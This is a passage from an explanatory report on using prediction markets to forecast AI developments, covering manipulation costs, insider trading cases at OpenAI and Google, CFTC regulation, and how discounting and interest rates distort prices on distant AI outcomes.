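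Larger pushes may be less successful. Manifold's users undid Alexander's push from 5% to 95% within an hour. The LMSR arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose b is $10,000 and the true chance is 50%. The table shows what a manipulator must spend to raise the price, and how much of that she should expect to lose:

| Price after the push | Money spent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $1,054 | $50 |
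| 80% | $9,163 | $2,231 |

Whoever moves the price back to 50% can expect to gain exactly what the manipulator loses. Hardly anyone will investigate a five-point error for $50, but $2,231 is enough to justify an afternoon's work. A large manipulation therefore adds to the sponsor's subsidy, and Hanson and Oprea (2009) argued that a manipulator can make a prediction market more accurate.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that traders can resist manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders in an experimental market to distort its price, and found that this did not make the price less accurate. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. That is much easier when people know that somebody is trying to manipulate the market, and Manifold's users had no particular reason to suspect a plausible change of five points.

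In a real market it can be hard to tell manipulation from confidence. DL News reports that during the 2024 campaign a French trader known as Théo had $42 million in election bets on Polymarket, spread across four accounts, and at one point held over 20% of the contracts on a Trump victory. Trump won and Théo was paid, but a manipulator with the same amount of money would have had the same effect on the price. The market did become harder to move over its ten months, and Nechepurenko cites research showing that the price impact of an order of a given size fell by more than 90%.

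Small manipulations of the price matter most when a decision depends on a threshold. The labour department in the earlier example should open its $10 million retraining centre if the chance of layoffs is above 25%. Suppose the true chance and the market price are both 22%, and the sponsor has set b at $104,000. A builder that wants the contract for the centre could raise the price to 27% by spending about $6,900, of which it would expect to lose about $690. If nobody corrected the price, the department would spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $8.8 million.

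Making b ten times larger would raise the builder's expected loss to only about $6,900, but the sponsor's maximum loss to about $720,000. Commissioning an independent forecast and publishing it beside the price would be cheaper for the department. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47% of the change within a week, compared with 23% for the others. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, but with a second forecast the department could also see when a price just above its threshold might be wrong.

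## Bringing in informed traders

A subsidy can pay people to trade, but the price won't become more accurate unless some of them know something relevant. A useful market needs traders who know different things and other people who will take the opposite side of their bets.

A prediction market needs traders with different sources of information, not just a lot of traders. Suppose ten people each estimate the chance of an event, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the ten estimates has a typical error of about 3 points. If they all read the same newsletters, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has a typical error of about 9 points, and ten more readers of those newsletters would barely reduce it. Adding a chip supplier, a safety tester or a recruiter would help much more, because they learn things from their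 work that the newsletter readers don't know.

### Who trades AI contracts

Very little is publicly known about who trades AI contracts. Polymarket's users trade through wallets, which are cryptocurrency accounts that needn't carry a real name, and one person can open several. Théo, the French trader who bet on Trump in 2024, had four accounts. Counting wallets can therefore overstate the number of traders and understate how concentrated the money is.

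The amounts bet on AI contracts vary widely. Bets on a new OpenAI model once reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI had drawn only about $155 per trader by June 2026. Across all of Polymarket, about 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer, but there seems to be no such estimate for AI contracts alone.

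The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may eventually have data on who trades certain event contracts. In November 2026 it finalised a rule on how exchanges and brokers must report data on these contracts, with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. Firms must comply in stages, some of them not before July 2027, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*. The data probably won't cover Polymarket's international platform, which operates outside the US system.

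Traders can be informed without being insiders, who get non-public information through a job or other position of trust. Foster McCoy, the day trader who bet against GPT-5, did well because he read a public ranking more carefully than other people. But careful reading of public sources can't reveal a laboratory's unpublished test results.

### Why some people want insiders to trade

Laboratory staff know the most about unreleased models. They may know that a model has failed a safety test, or that a planned release has slipped by two months. Robin Hanson and others argue that the public benefits when they trade. If an engineer knows about the delay and bets against a September release, the price falls, and customers and regulators can see it. She doesn't have to convince a journalist or get her employer to announce the delay.

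The argument is strongest when the insider also has a reason to explain what she knows. In Hanson's neutrino story, the laboratory published its result because it needed to persuade other physicists before it could sell its bets at a profit. Someone whose contract pays out in three weeks can buy quietly and wait without persuading anybody, and she makes more money if the price stays wrong while she is buying.

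### What insiders cost other traders

The insider's profit comes from the other traders' losses. In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of how a market maker protects herself when some of her customers know more than she does.

In a simple version, an event has an even chance of happening. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one contract. A fraction *a* of them know the outcome, so they buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't. The others buy or sell at random. The market maker can't tell them apart, and competition keeps her average profit at zero.

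Half of all traders buy. The chance that the event will happen and that the next trader buys is:

½ × [a + (1 − a)/2] = (1 + a)/4

Dividing this by ½, the chance of a purchase, gives the chance of the event once somebody has bought. The market maker must charge that much to break even:

ask = (1 + a)/2

By the same reasoning she will pay (1 − a)/2 for a contract, so the bid-ask spread equals a. With 20% insiders, she sells at 60 cents. She loses 40 cents to each insider who buys and makes an average of 10 cents from each of the other buyers, who outnumber the insiders four to one.

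Insiders also make the price more informative. Each purchase leads the market maker to multiply her odds on the event, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, by (1 + a)/(1 − a). Each sale leads her to divide them by the same amount. If the event is going to happen, purchases gradually outnumber sales, and she works out that somebody knows something:

| Share of insiders | Bid and ask | Average loss of an uninformed trader | Average number of trades before her estimate passes 95% |
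|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49¢ and 51¢ | 1¢ | 3,700 |
| 20% | 40¢ and 60¢ | 10¢ | 40 |
| 50% | 25¢ and 75¢ | 25¢ | 6 |

Supporters and critics of insider trading are both right here, because insiders make the price adjust faster but also make trading expensive. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has argued that its prices can withstand a small number of informed traders, according to tportal's *Googleov inženjer optužen za malverzacije na Polymarketu oko Year-In-Search za 2025*. His claim holds in the model if the number of informed traders is small and stays small relative to the number of other traders.

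The spread may not stay small, because uninformed traders can leave. If insiders make up 20% of traders and half of the uninformed traders leave, the insiders' share rises to a third, and the market maker now buys at 33 cents and sells at 67. The wider spread drives away more people. Eventually the insiders have nobody left to trade with, and nobody can learn anything from the price.

The model also limits each trader to one contract, while a real insider can buy thousands. One well-funded insider can therefore harm a market maker as much as many small ones can.

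A sponsor could pay this cost by running an LMSR market maker, which doesn't widen its spread when insiders trade. With b at $10,000 and a starting price of 50%, the sponsor could lose at most $6,931, even if insiders trade. That would be cheap for an early warning about a dangerous model. However, ordinary traders who buy after an insider starts selling would still lose money.

The problem is also much smaller for contracts on employment. Nobody at a laboratory knows how many bookkeepers the BLS will count next year, so Fradkin and Karger could exclude laboratory staff from those markets without losing much.

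### Secrets, leaks and sabotage

The other objections remain even if a sponsor provides money. Most employees have promised to keep their employer's secrets, and a firm that can't trust its staff will share less with them.

Trades can also reveal dangerous secrets. A fall in the price of a contract on a release date might reveal a delay to a competitor, which does the public little harm. But a sudden rise in the price of a contract on whether a company's new model can help make a biological weapon could show criminals which model to steal. The same worry already exists about military secrets. In a ruling described below, a federal judge cited published reports that foreign adversaries search prediction-market trades for signs of US operations.

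An insider may also be able to change the outcome. Suppose an engineer spends $10,000 on 50,000 contracts at 20 cents each, and each contract pays $1 if a model misses its release deadline. She gains $40,000 if the release is a day late, and she might be able to cause that delay just by reporting a bug late or approving something slowly. A contract on a safety incident is worse, because it could reward someone for not fixing a known fault.

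Limiting each person's stake would help. If the engineer could stake only $500, she would gain $2,000 from the delay, which is probably not worth her job. But the limit would also reduce the reward for revealing a delay she didn't cause.

### OpenAI's employee and the new wallets

In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED, says that the company named Polymarket but didn't identify the employee or the trades. Outsiders can't check the company's finding or tell whether the trades moved any price.

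The public evidence comes from Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, which identified 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events across 60 wallets. Someone used a new wallet to bet on Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive in November 2023, made more than $16,000, and then stopped trading from it. Bets from 13 new wallets totaled over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

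A search for suspicious winners will find some even if nobody cheated. Suppose 1,000 new wallets each bet on a different piece of OpenAI news at 20 cents, and their owners have no inside information. If the prices are accurate, about 200 will win at long odds. To judge the 77 positions, one would need to know how many similar bets lost.

The thirteen wallets look more suspicious because of the size and timing of their bets. But they all bet on the same launch, so their success amounts to one correct guess, and they may all belong to one person. A public hint about the launch could also have prompted the bets. Insider trading seems the more likely explanation for at least some of these positions, but nobody has proved it in court.

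Even if all of these traders were insiders, the public learned very little from their trades. Altman was back within five days. Someone who noticed the browser bets immediately would have learned about a new browser a few hours early, and it's hard to think of a decision this would have changed.

### The Google engineer

A second case has produced far more evidence. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lived in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC sued him the same day. In their announcement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the prosecutors stress that everything in the complaint is an allegation.

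Every December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the year's top search trends. Prosecutors allege that between 15 October and 4 December 2025, Spagnuolo looked up the list's confidential data with an internal tool and then bet about $2.75 million on roughly 25 Polymarket contracts under the name AlphaRaccoon. They put his profit at about $1.2 million.

His largest reported bets were against famous people. Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes the stakes and average prices from the complaint. The last column works out the profit on each bet if he held it to the end:

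| Outcome he allegedly bet against | Stake | Average price of "no" | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori is the most searched person | $937,688 | 85¢ | $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV is the most searched person | $613,587 | 56¢ | $482,000 |
| Donald Trump is the most searched person | $509,149 | 90¢ | $57,000 |
| Donald Trump is in the top five | $171,612 | 66¢ | $88,000 |

These four bets would account for about two-thirds of the alleged profit. The bet on the Pope was the most informative, because the trader bought at prices that implied a 44% chance that the Pope would come first.

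The actual winner was the singer D4vd. About three hours after looking at the data, Spagnuolo allegedly bet $381 on him at a price near zero, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Engineer Used Confidential Search Data to Win $1.2 Million*. Spagnuolo had earlier bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, and switched when Google's internal numbers changed. Anyone who copied his first bets would have backed the wrong person. Insiders in the Glosten–Milgrom model know the outcome, but a real insider may know only that week's figures.

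The trades could in principle have informed the public up to seven weeks early, but people had no way to distinguish them from the bets of a rich and confident gambler. TechSpot's *Google engineer charged after allegedly using confidential data* reports that Discord and X users were speculating about an insider by early December, and Google published the list on 4 December. The information was about which celebrities people had looked up, and Google was going to announce it anyway.

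Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges on 2 September. As Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) recounts from a WIRED report, he isn't outright denying that he made money from Google's information. His lawyers make three arguments:

- The bets were not swaps, the type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. If they were, a bet on a local ping-pong match would be one too.
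- The US has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform.
- The information had no commercial value to Google.

The court appears not to have ruled on his motion yet, but one of its judges has ruled on similar arguments in another case.

### What the Venezuela ruling changes

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Special Forces soldier, allegedly opened a Polymarket account on 26 December 2025 and used classified information to bet on events in Venezuela. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January, and prosecutors say Van Dyke made more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, his trades could have given both the public and Maduro at most eight days' warning.

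On 26 October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the charges. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), she held that the Commodity Exchange Act, like securities law, covers traders who misuse information entrusted to them, and that military secrets can count as property under wire fraud law. She noted that Van Dyke had a financial reason to keep the operation secret, because publicity would have destroyed his advantage. That goes against the idea that insiders trade and then tell everyone.

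The judge left the question of whether the contracts were swaps for trial. The statute requires a swap to concern an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence" (quoted in Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?*, 2026). Prosecutors argue that owners of Venezuelan debt could have used the contracts as insurance.

This may be harder to show for Google's list. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) points out that the results mainly affect Google's own revenue. It may also be hard to show that the list had commercial value. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the wire-fraud conviction of a former executive of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, because the secret he had traded on was not central to the company's business. The commodities-fraud charge against Spagnuolo doesn't require the information to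 be property, so it could survive even if the wire-fraud charge fails.

Staff at an AI laboratory would have weaker defences than Spagnuolo. An unreleased model's results and release date are central to the business, and a major release can affect the share prices of chipmakers and software companies. Those living in the US also couldn't argue that they were foreigners on a foreign platform.

Neither man has been tried. On 1 December the judge in the Venezuela case was still considering what Van Dyke could tell a jury. *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers Relevant* (Brush, 2026) reports that Van Dyke wants to point to other people's bets on Maduro's capture as a sign that he didn't think he was breaking the law.

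### Who may trade in late 2026

OpenAI bans employees from using non-public information in outside financial markets. Google told CBS News, in *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, that betting on confidential information is a serious breach of its policies. It also said Spagnuolo had used a tool available to all employees, so in this case anyone at the company was a potential insider. Sidley warns that many firms' policies still cover only shares and bonds.

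Kalshi and Polymarket also ban insider trading, but they have to detect it to enforce the ban. Kalshi compares its customers' names with lists of campaign staff, who may not trade on elections, and searches social media and employment records for links between bettors and events. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and, by its own account, more than that in the first three months of 2026. An investigation isn't proof of a violation, and these counts don't show how many insiders Kalshi missed.

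Lists of names work less well for AI than for campaigns, which have to report their salaried staff to the government. Laboratories don't publish a list of the engineers who have seen a new model. In June 2026 one leading platform said it would make some users verify their employer before trading in riskier markets, according to Sidley. That would help the exchange block an engineer, but perhaps not a relative trading on her information.

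US law allows people to trade on better information, as long as they don't misuse information that somebody entrusted to them. McCoy was free to profit from reading the rules closely. The call-centre manager in this report's first example could use her general experience of chatbots, but she might be at legal risk if she traded on a confidential plan to close her firm's call centres.

Stricter rules cover information from the federal government. A Bureau of Labor Statistics employee who saw the employment figures early could not legally trade on them, and neither could anyone who stole them. The same should apply to a government tester who saw how an unreleased model performed. Prosecutors don't need to show that such information is property.

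According to Legal 500, the CFTC can also sue an employer that ignored warning signs or failed to supervise a trader. That gives laboratories another reason to ban all trading on AI contracts, including harmless trades.

### What an exchange may list

The CFTC can block contracts that involve war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Under rules it proposed in June 2026, such contracts are "highly likely" to fail this test, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. The CFTC would weigh a contract's value for insurance and information against the risks of manipulation, unclear settlement and insider trading.

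The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* reports the CFTC's example of a terrorism contract, a bet on whether Islamic State would kill more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad. The proposal contrasts this with a bet on airport security screening. By analogy, an exchange probably could not list a contract on a terrorist attack planned with an AI model, but it could probably list one on whether Congress will require laboratories to test their models for knowledge about weapons.

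The insider-trading factor is a problem for anyone who wants markets to reveal what is happening inside AI laboratories, because a contract on an unreleased model is most useful when somebody already knows a lot about the model, which is also when the risk of insider trading is greatest.

The details may still change. *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026) reported on 23 November that the CFTC had sent a final rule to the White House for review.

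Several states say that much of this trading is gambling and that they should regulate it. RotoWire's *Google Engineer Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* lists Wisconsin, Nevada, New York, Minnesota, Illinois and Massachusetts among those that have sued the exchanges, ordered them to stop or passed laws against sports contracts. On 3 November a federal appeals court refused to temporarily protect Kalshi and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase from gambling regulators in New York and Connecticut, according to Keely's *2nd Circ. Denies Kalshi, Coinbase Enforcement Shields* (2026).

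The dispute is mainly about sport, but it affects AI markets in two ways. Kalshi depends on sport for most of its trading, so losing it would leave the exchange with much less money to run other markets. The states also argue, as Spagnuolo does, that event contracts aren't swaps, according to Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation quoted in the WIRED report. He expects the Supreme Court to decide the question. If the court agreed that they aren't swaps, the exchanges could lose their federal protection from state gambling laws, and the CFTC could lose its main tool against insiders.

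### Lawful ways out of a laboratory

A laboratory can publish what it knows before anyone trades on it. Suppose a contract on whether a model will pass a certain test by June trades at 40 cents. The laboratory publishes interim results, and the price rises to 70. An employee who thinks the true chance is 75% then buys, if her employer and the exchange allow it, and the price rises a little further. Nearly all of the improvement in the forecast came from the publication. The market still usefully turns a technical result into a single number, but it gives the laboratory no reason to publish bad news.

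An employer could also let staff trade on what they know, provided the staff announced their orders a day in advance under their own names. In *United States v. O'Hagan*, the 1997 case that the Venezuela judge relied on, the Supreme Court said that a person who tells the information's owner about a plan to trade on it isn't deceiving the owner, though other laws may still apply. The announcement would also protect market makers, who could change their prices before the order arrived. But it would take away most of the employee's profit, so someone would have to pay her to take part. A laboratory seems unlikely to agree to this while regulators are looking for insiders.

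A more promising route is an internal market with published prices. The laboratory would give each employee, say, $200 to bet with, let them keep their winnings, and publish the price of each contract every week. Only employees would trade, so no outsider would lose money to them. With an LMSR market maker and b at $10,000, twenty questions starting at 50% would cost at most another $139,000. Lawyers would still need to check that the scheme didn't count as an unlicensed exchange or as gambling, though it would be less likely to if nobody could lose their own money.

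*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% less squared error than those of the firms' own experts. Google's traders were too optimistic about their company, though. That could be a bigger problem at a laboratory whose staff own valuable shares, because an engineer with $2 million in shares has more to gain from a reassuring price than from winning a $200 bet.

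The laboratory could also ask only easy questions or stop publishing when a price became embarrassing. An outside body should therefore choose the questions, run the market and hide individual trades from managers. The laboratory would have to commit for a year or more, and the outside body could announce every question the laboratory asked it to withdraw. The outside body could delay publishing prices that might help an attacker, or give them only to a regulator.

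Once a price was public, anyone could lawfully use it to trade on Kalshi or Polymarket. If laboratory staff gave a model an 80% chance of passing its safety tests by June and outside traders stayed at 50%, readers would know that the outsiders either had other information or didn't trust the staff.

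## Pricing distant and catastrophic outcomes

Even a well-informed trader may leave a wrong price alone if the contract won't pay out for many years. Suppose she thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening within nine years, and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested at that rate grows to $1.42 in nine years, so an expected payout of 20 cents is worth about 14 cents today, and she buys Yes only below that price. If she bets against the event by buying No, her expected payout is 80 cents, which is worth 56 cents today. She therefore buys No only when Yes costs more than 44 cents.

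A trader who gives an event a 20% chance is better off leaving her money where it is when Yes costs between 14 and 44 cents. If every trader agreed with her, nobody would have a reason to push the price to 20 cents from anywhere in that range. The problem is worst for very unlikely events. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance won't bet against it until Yes costs more than 31 cents, so the price could stay at 30 cents for years even if every trader put the chance at 2%.

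A trader doesn't have to hold her contracts for nine years. She could bet against the event when Yes costs 30 cents and take her profit if the price falls to 20 cents next year. But her profit then depends on when other traders correct the price, and they have the same reason to wait.

### Paying interest on locked funds

An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on the money that traders have tied up. The table shows which prices the trader would leave alone if she still believed the chance was 20% and could still earn 4% elsewhere:

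| Years until payout | No interest | 3% interest on her stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19¢ to 23¢ | 20¢ to 21¢ |
| 3 | 18¢ to 29¢ | 19¢ to 22¢ |
| 9 | 14¢ to 44¢ | 18¢ to 28¢ |
| 20 | 9¢ to 63¢ | 14¢ to 42¢ |

If the exchange paid the full 4%, the gap would close and she would trade at any price other than 20 cents.

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as idle cash in 2024. Polymarket introduced a 4% "holding reward" in 2025, but only on selected long-dated markets, such as those on the 2028 presidential election. Both companies can change their terms, so a sponsor should check whether a planned AI contract would qualify. If it wouldn't, the sponsor could pay the interest itself, which at 4% would come to $4,000 a year for $100,000 locked up.

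A trader who gets 4% a year from the exchange but expects to earn 7% from stocks still won't trade while the price is between about 14 and 43 cents. The exchange could invest the stakes in a stock fund and pay winners in units of the fund. This would suit a question unrelated to stock prices, but advanced AI might make those units worth far more, or far less, in exactly the cases where Yes wins.

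### When the winnings are worthless

Paying interest can't fix the pricing of a contract on human extinction. Nobody could ever collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out within ten years, so a buyer who plans to hold it should pay nothing, even if she thinks extinction is almost certain.

A trader who bets against extinction collects $1 per contract if humanity survives. Her savings are also useful only if humanity survives, so the risk of extinction cancels out when she compares the two. If her savings earn 4% a year, she takes the bet only when Yes costs more than 32 cents, whether she puts the risk at 1% or 90%. If the exchange also paid her 4% interest, she would take the bet at any Yes price above zero. The price therefore contains no information about the risk in either case.

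Less extreme outcomes distort the price but don't make it meaningless. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by some date. In half of those cases she expects money to be useless, perhaps because goods have become free or a government has seized private wealth. If she doesn't buy the contract, she will hold the cash until that date.

Her cash will be useful in 80% of cases: the 60% without AGI, and the 20% where AGI arrives and money keeps its value. A Yes contract pays useful money only in that last 20%, so she values it at 20/80 of a dollar, or 25 cents, although she thinks the chance of AGI is 40%.

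The same calculation covers people who would need money more, or less, after the event. Let q be the chance of the event, and m the value of a dollar if it happens relative to a dollar if it doesn't. A Yes contract is then worth:

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

With q at 40%, the result depends heavily on m:

| What a trader expects if AGI arrives | m | Value of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0¢ |
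| Her income is four times as high | ¼ | 14¢ |
| Money is useless in half of cases | ½ | 25¢ |
| Nothing changes for her | 1 | 40¢ |
| She loses her job and needs money twice as much | 2 | 57¢ |

The second row assumes that a dollar loses value in proportion to a person's income. All five traders put the chance of AGI at 40%, but to work back to that figure from the price, a reader would have to know who was trading and what they expected. Contracts on whether a company will announce AGI have the same problem, and they are also only loosely connected to the technology.

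Very fast growth could also raise interest rates, which matters if a contract pays on a fixed date. Suppose AGI arrives four years before the contract pays out and interest rates jump to 30%. A Yes share is then certain to pay a dollar, but a dollar in four years is worth only 35 cents today. A contract should therefore pay as soon as the event happens.

### Chaining short markets to a distant question

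A sponsor can avoid most of these problems by asking about something that will happen sooner, but it is hard to connect the answer to the distant question.

Say a ministry wants to know whether bookkeeping employment will halve by 2035. It opens a market on whether an AI model will pass a stated test of office tasks by the end of 2027, and the price is 40 cents. A panel of forecasters estimates a 35% chance that employment will halve if a model passes, and 10% if none does. The combined estimate is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10%, or 20%. If the price rises to 70 cents, the estimate rises to about 28%.

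A correlation is enough here because the ministry isn't deciding whether a model should pass the test, so it doesn't matter whether passing causes the job losses or only gives warning of them. But traders have money only on the 40%. If the panel should have said 60% instead of 35%, the original estimate should have been 30%, and no trader could have profited by correcting it. The ministry can check some of the panel's other estimates sooner, for example by asking the panel how well the test would predict employment in 2029. Nobody can check an estimate of the link between early AI accidents and extinction in this way.

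Another way is to link a series of one-year contracts. The first pays whatever price the second has a year later, the second pays the price of the third, and only the last pays according to the outcome. This locks up a trader's money for one year at a time, but the small pricing gaps in each contract add up. If she expects the price to be at the low end of its range every year, nine contracts bring her back to 14 cents. Each contract would need to pay interest, and someone could profit by manipulating the price on the day it determines a payout. Averaging the price over a month would make this harder.

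### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

Someone who expects the world to end can still profit from betting on it if she gets the money beforehand. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet is effectively a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. For a borrower who would spend the $100 straight away and values money 2% less for each year's delay, a certain repayment of $200 in 2030 would cost about $155 in today's terms. The loan is therefore a good deal for her if she thinks the chance of doom is above roughly 35%.

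However, she could get much the same bet from a bank. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out, a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average. She would gain from borrowing at any interest rate below 100%. If a bank charges less than Caplan's 5.5%, she should borrow from the bank. We therefore can't read Caplan's terms as odds unless we know what else the two men could have done with the money.

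An exchange would also struggle to offer such bets. It normally makes traders deposit enough to cover their possible losses, but someone who had to lock up $200 to receive $100 would have less money to spend. Caplan trusted Yudkowsky to pay him thirteen years later, but a market with thousands of anonymous users would need credit checks and a way to collect debts.

### Paying forecasters according to other forecasts

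Researchers have also tried to reward good forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, a forecaster earns more when her answer is closer to that of another group of skilled forecasters, who face the same incentive. If she cannot coordinate with them, her best guess at their answer may be the one that careful research supports.

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues tested this in 2021. On questions with checkable answers, people scored in this way forecast about as accurately as people scored on the real outcomes. They also asked two separate teams of skilled forecasters how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and the teams gave similar answers. The accuracy result is better evidence, because two teams can agree and both be wrong. But it comes from ordinary questions, where forecasters had learned from earlier successes and failures, and nobody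 has that kind of experience with human extinction.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a similar idea for a market. Participants report probabilities one after another, and the market has some chance of ending after each report. All but a few participants are then paid according to the final prediction. If that prediction is r and a participant reported p, her score is:

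r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

She gets the highest expected score by reporting the average value of r that she expects. Suppose she believes an event has a 30% chance, and she thinks someone with more information would say 60% with probability ¼ and 20% with probability ¾. The average is 30%, so she does best by reporting what she believes. This depends on the last participant knowing everything she knows and more, so the choice of that participant is central to the design.

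The same formula can also reward conformity. If everyone expects the others to say 5% because it sounds respectable, each of them earns most by saying 5%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, compares an ordinary market that settles on its own final price to a bubble, because nothing outside the market determines what its contracts are worth.

The review also discounts the success of a market that researchers ran in 2019 on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. The repeat experiments took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the results. Their accuracy is therefore no evidence that people would be accurate if they knew that only the final price would determine their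 pay.

### What interest rates might reveal about AI

People who lend trillions of dollars to governments for thirty years are betting on the distant future. In early 2023 Chow and colleagues argued that the interest rates on these loans reflect lenders' expectations about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

They start from a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

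r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the growth rate. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might die, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. People save less and borrow more if they expect to be much richer soon, and they also save less if they expect to die soon. Lenders can charge more in either case. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

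A loan avoids the main defect of an extinction contract because the borrower can use the money now. But the interest rate doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. In the baseline model, a 30-year real rate of 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe becomes 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone. The timing of transformative AI matters much more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
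|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

At the end of 2022, the actual 30-year rate in the US was 1.6%, below the 2.8% the model gives if there is no chance of transformative AI. In the inflation-linked bond data Chow and colleagues used, rates had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to come soon or the bond market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, they estimated that investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government debt.

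The evidence linking real interest rates to growth is better than the evidence linking them to extinction risk. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next ten years or more, though the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together. A later version of the paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds inflation surveys from 89 countries. The search for direct evidence on interest rates and extinction risk found almost nothing, so the evidence there is indirect. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

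A bet against bonds also pays only if other investors change their minds in time for the winner to spend the money. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone overnight has no reason to make this bet, though she could still borrow to spend more now.

### Why the sign is in dispute

Several economists doubt that AI would raise interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy much better goods in ten years, people may save more now, and rates could fall.

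Unequal gains could have the same effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection by arguing that wealthy investors matter most in setting asset prices, so their desire to spend would still raise rates. But if the winners mostly hold shares, people who expect to lose from AI could set the price of safe bonds. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because households compete to own wealth before AI arrives. Rates therefore move in opposite directions in his two models, depending on how AI divides the gains.

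Faster growth would also bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, so investors might accept a lower interest rate on it. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* warns that this also requires Congress to keep the extra money, as it failed to do when its tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve officials have also debated what AI means for interest rates.

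The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks.

To test whether the falls could be luck, the study compared them with those around 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, the result was statistically significant for 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039) but not for 30 (p = 0.132).

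They then divided the releases according to whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest the opposite. To explain the falls in a simple model, the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If all 30 releases had the second effect, that annual chance would have fallen by nearly three points in total. It's hard to believe that investors began with fears or hopes that large and lost them as AI improved.

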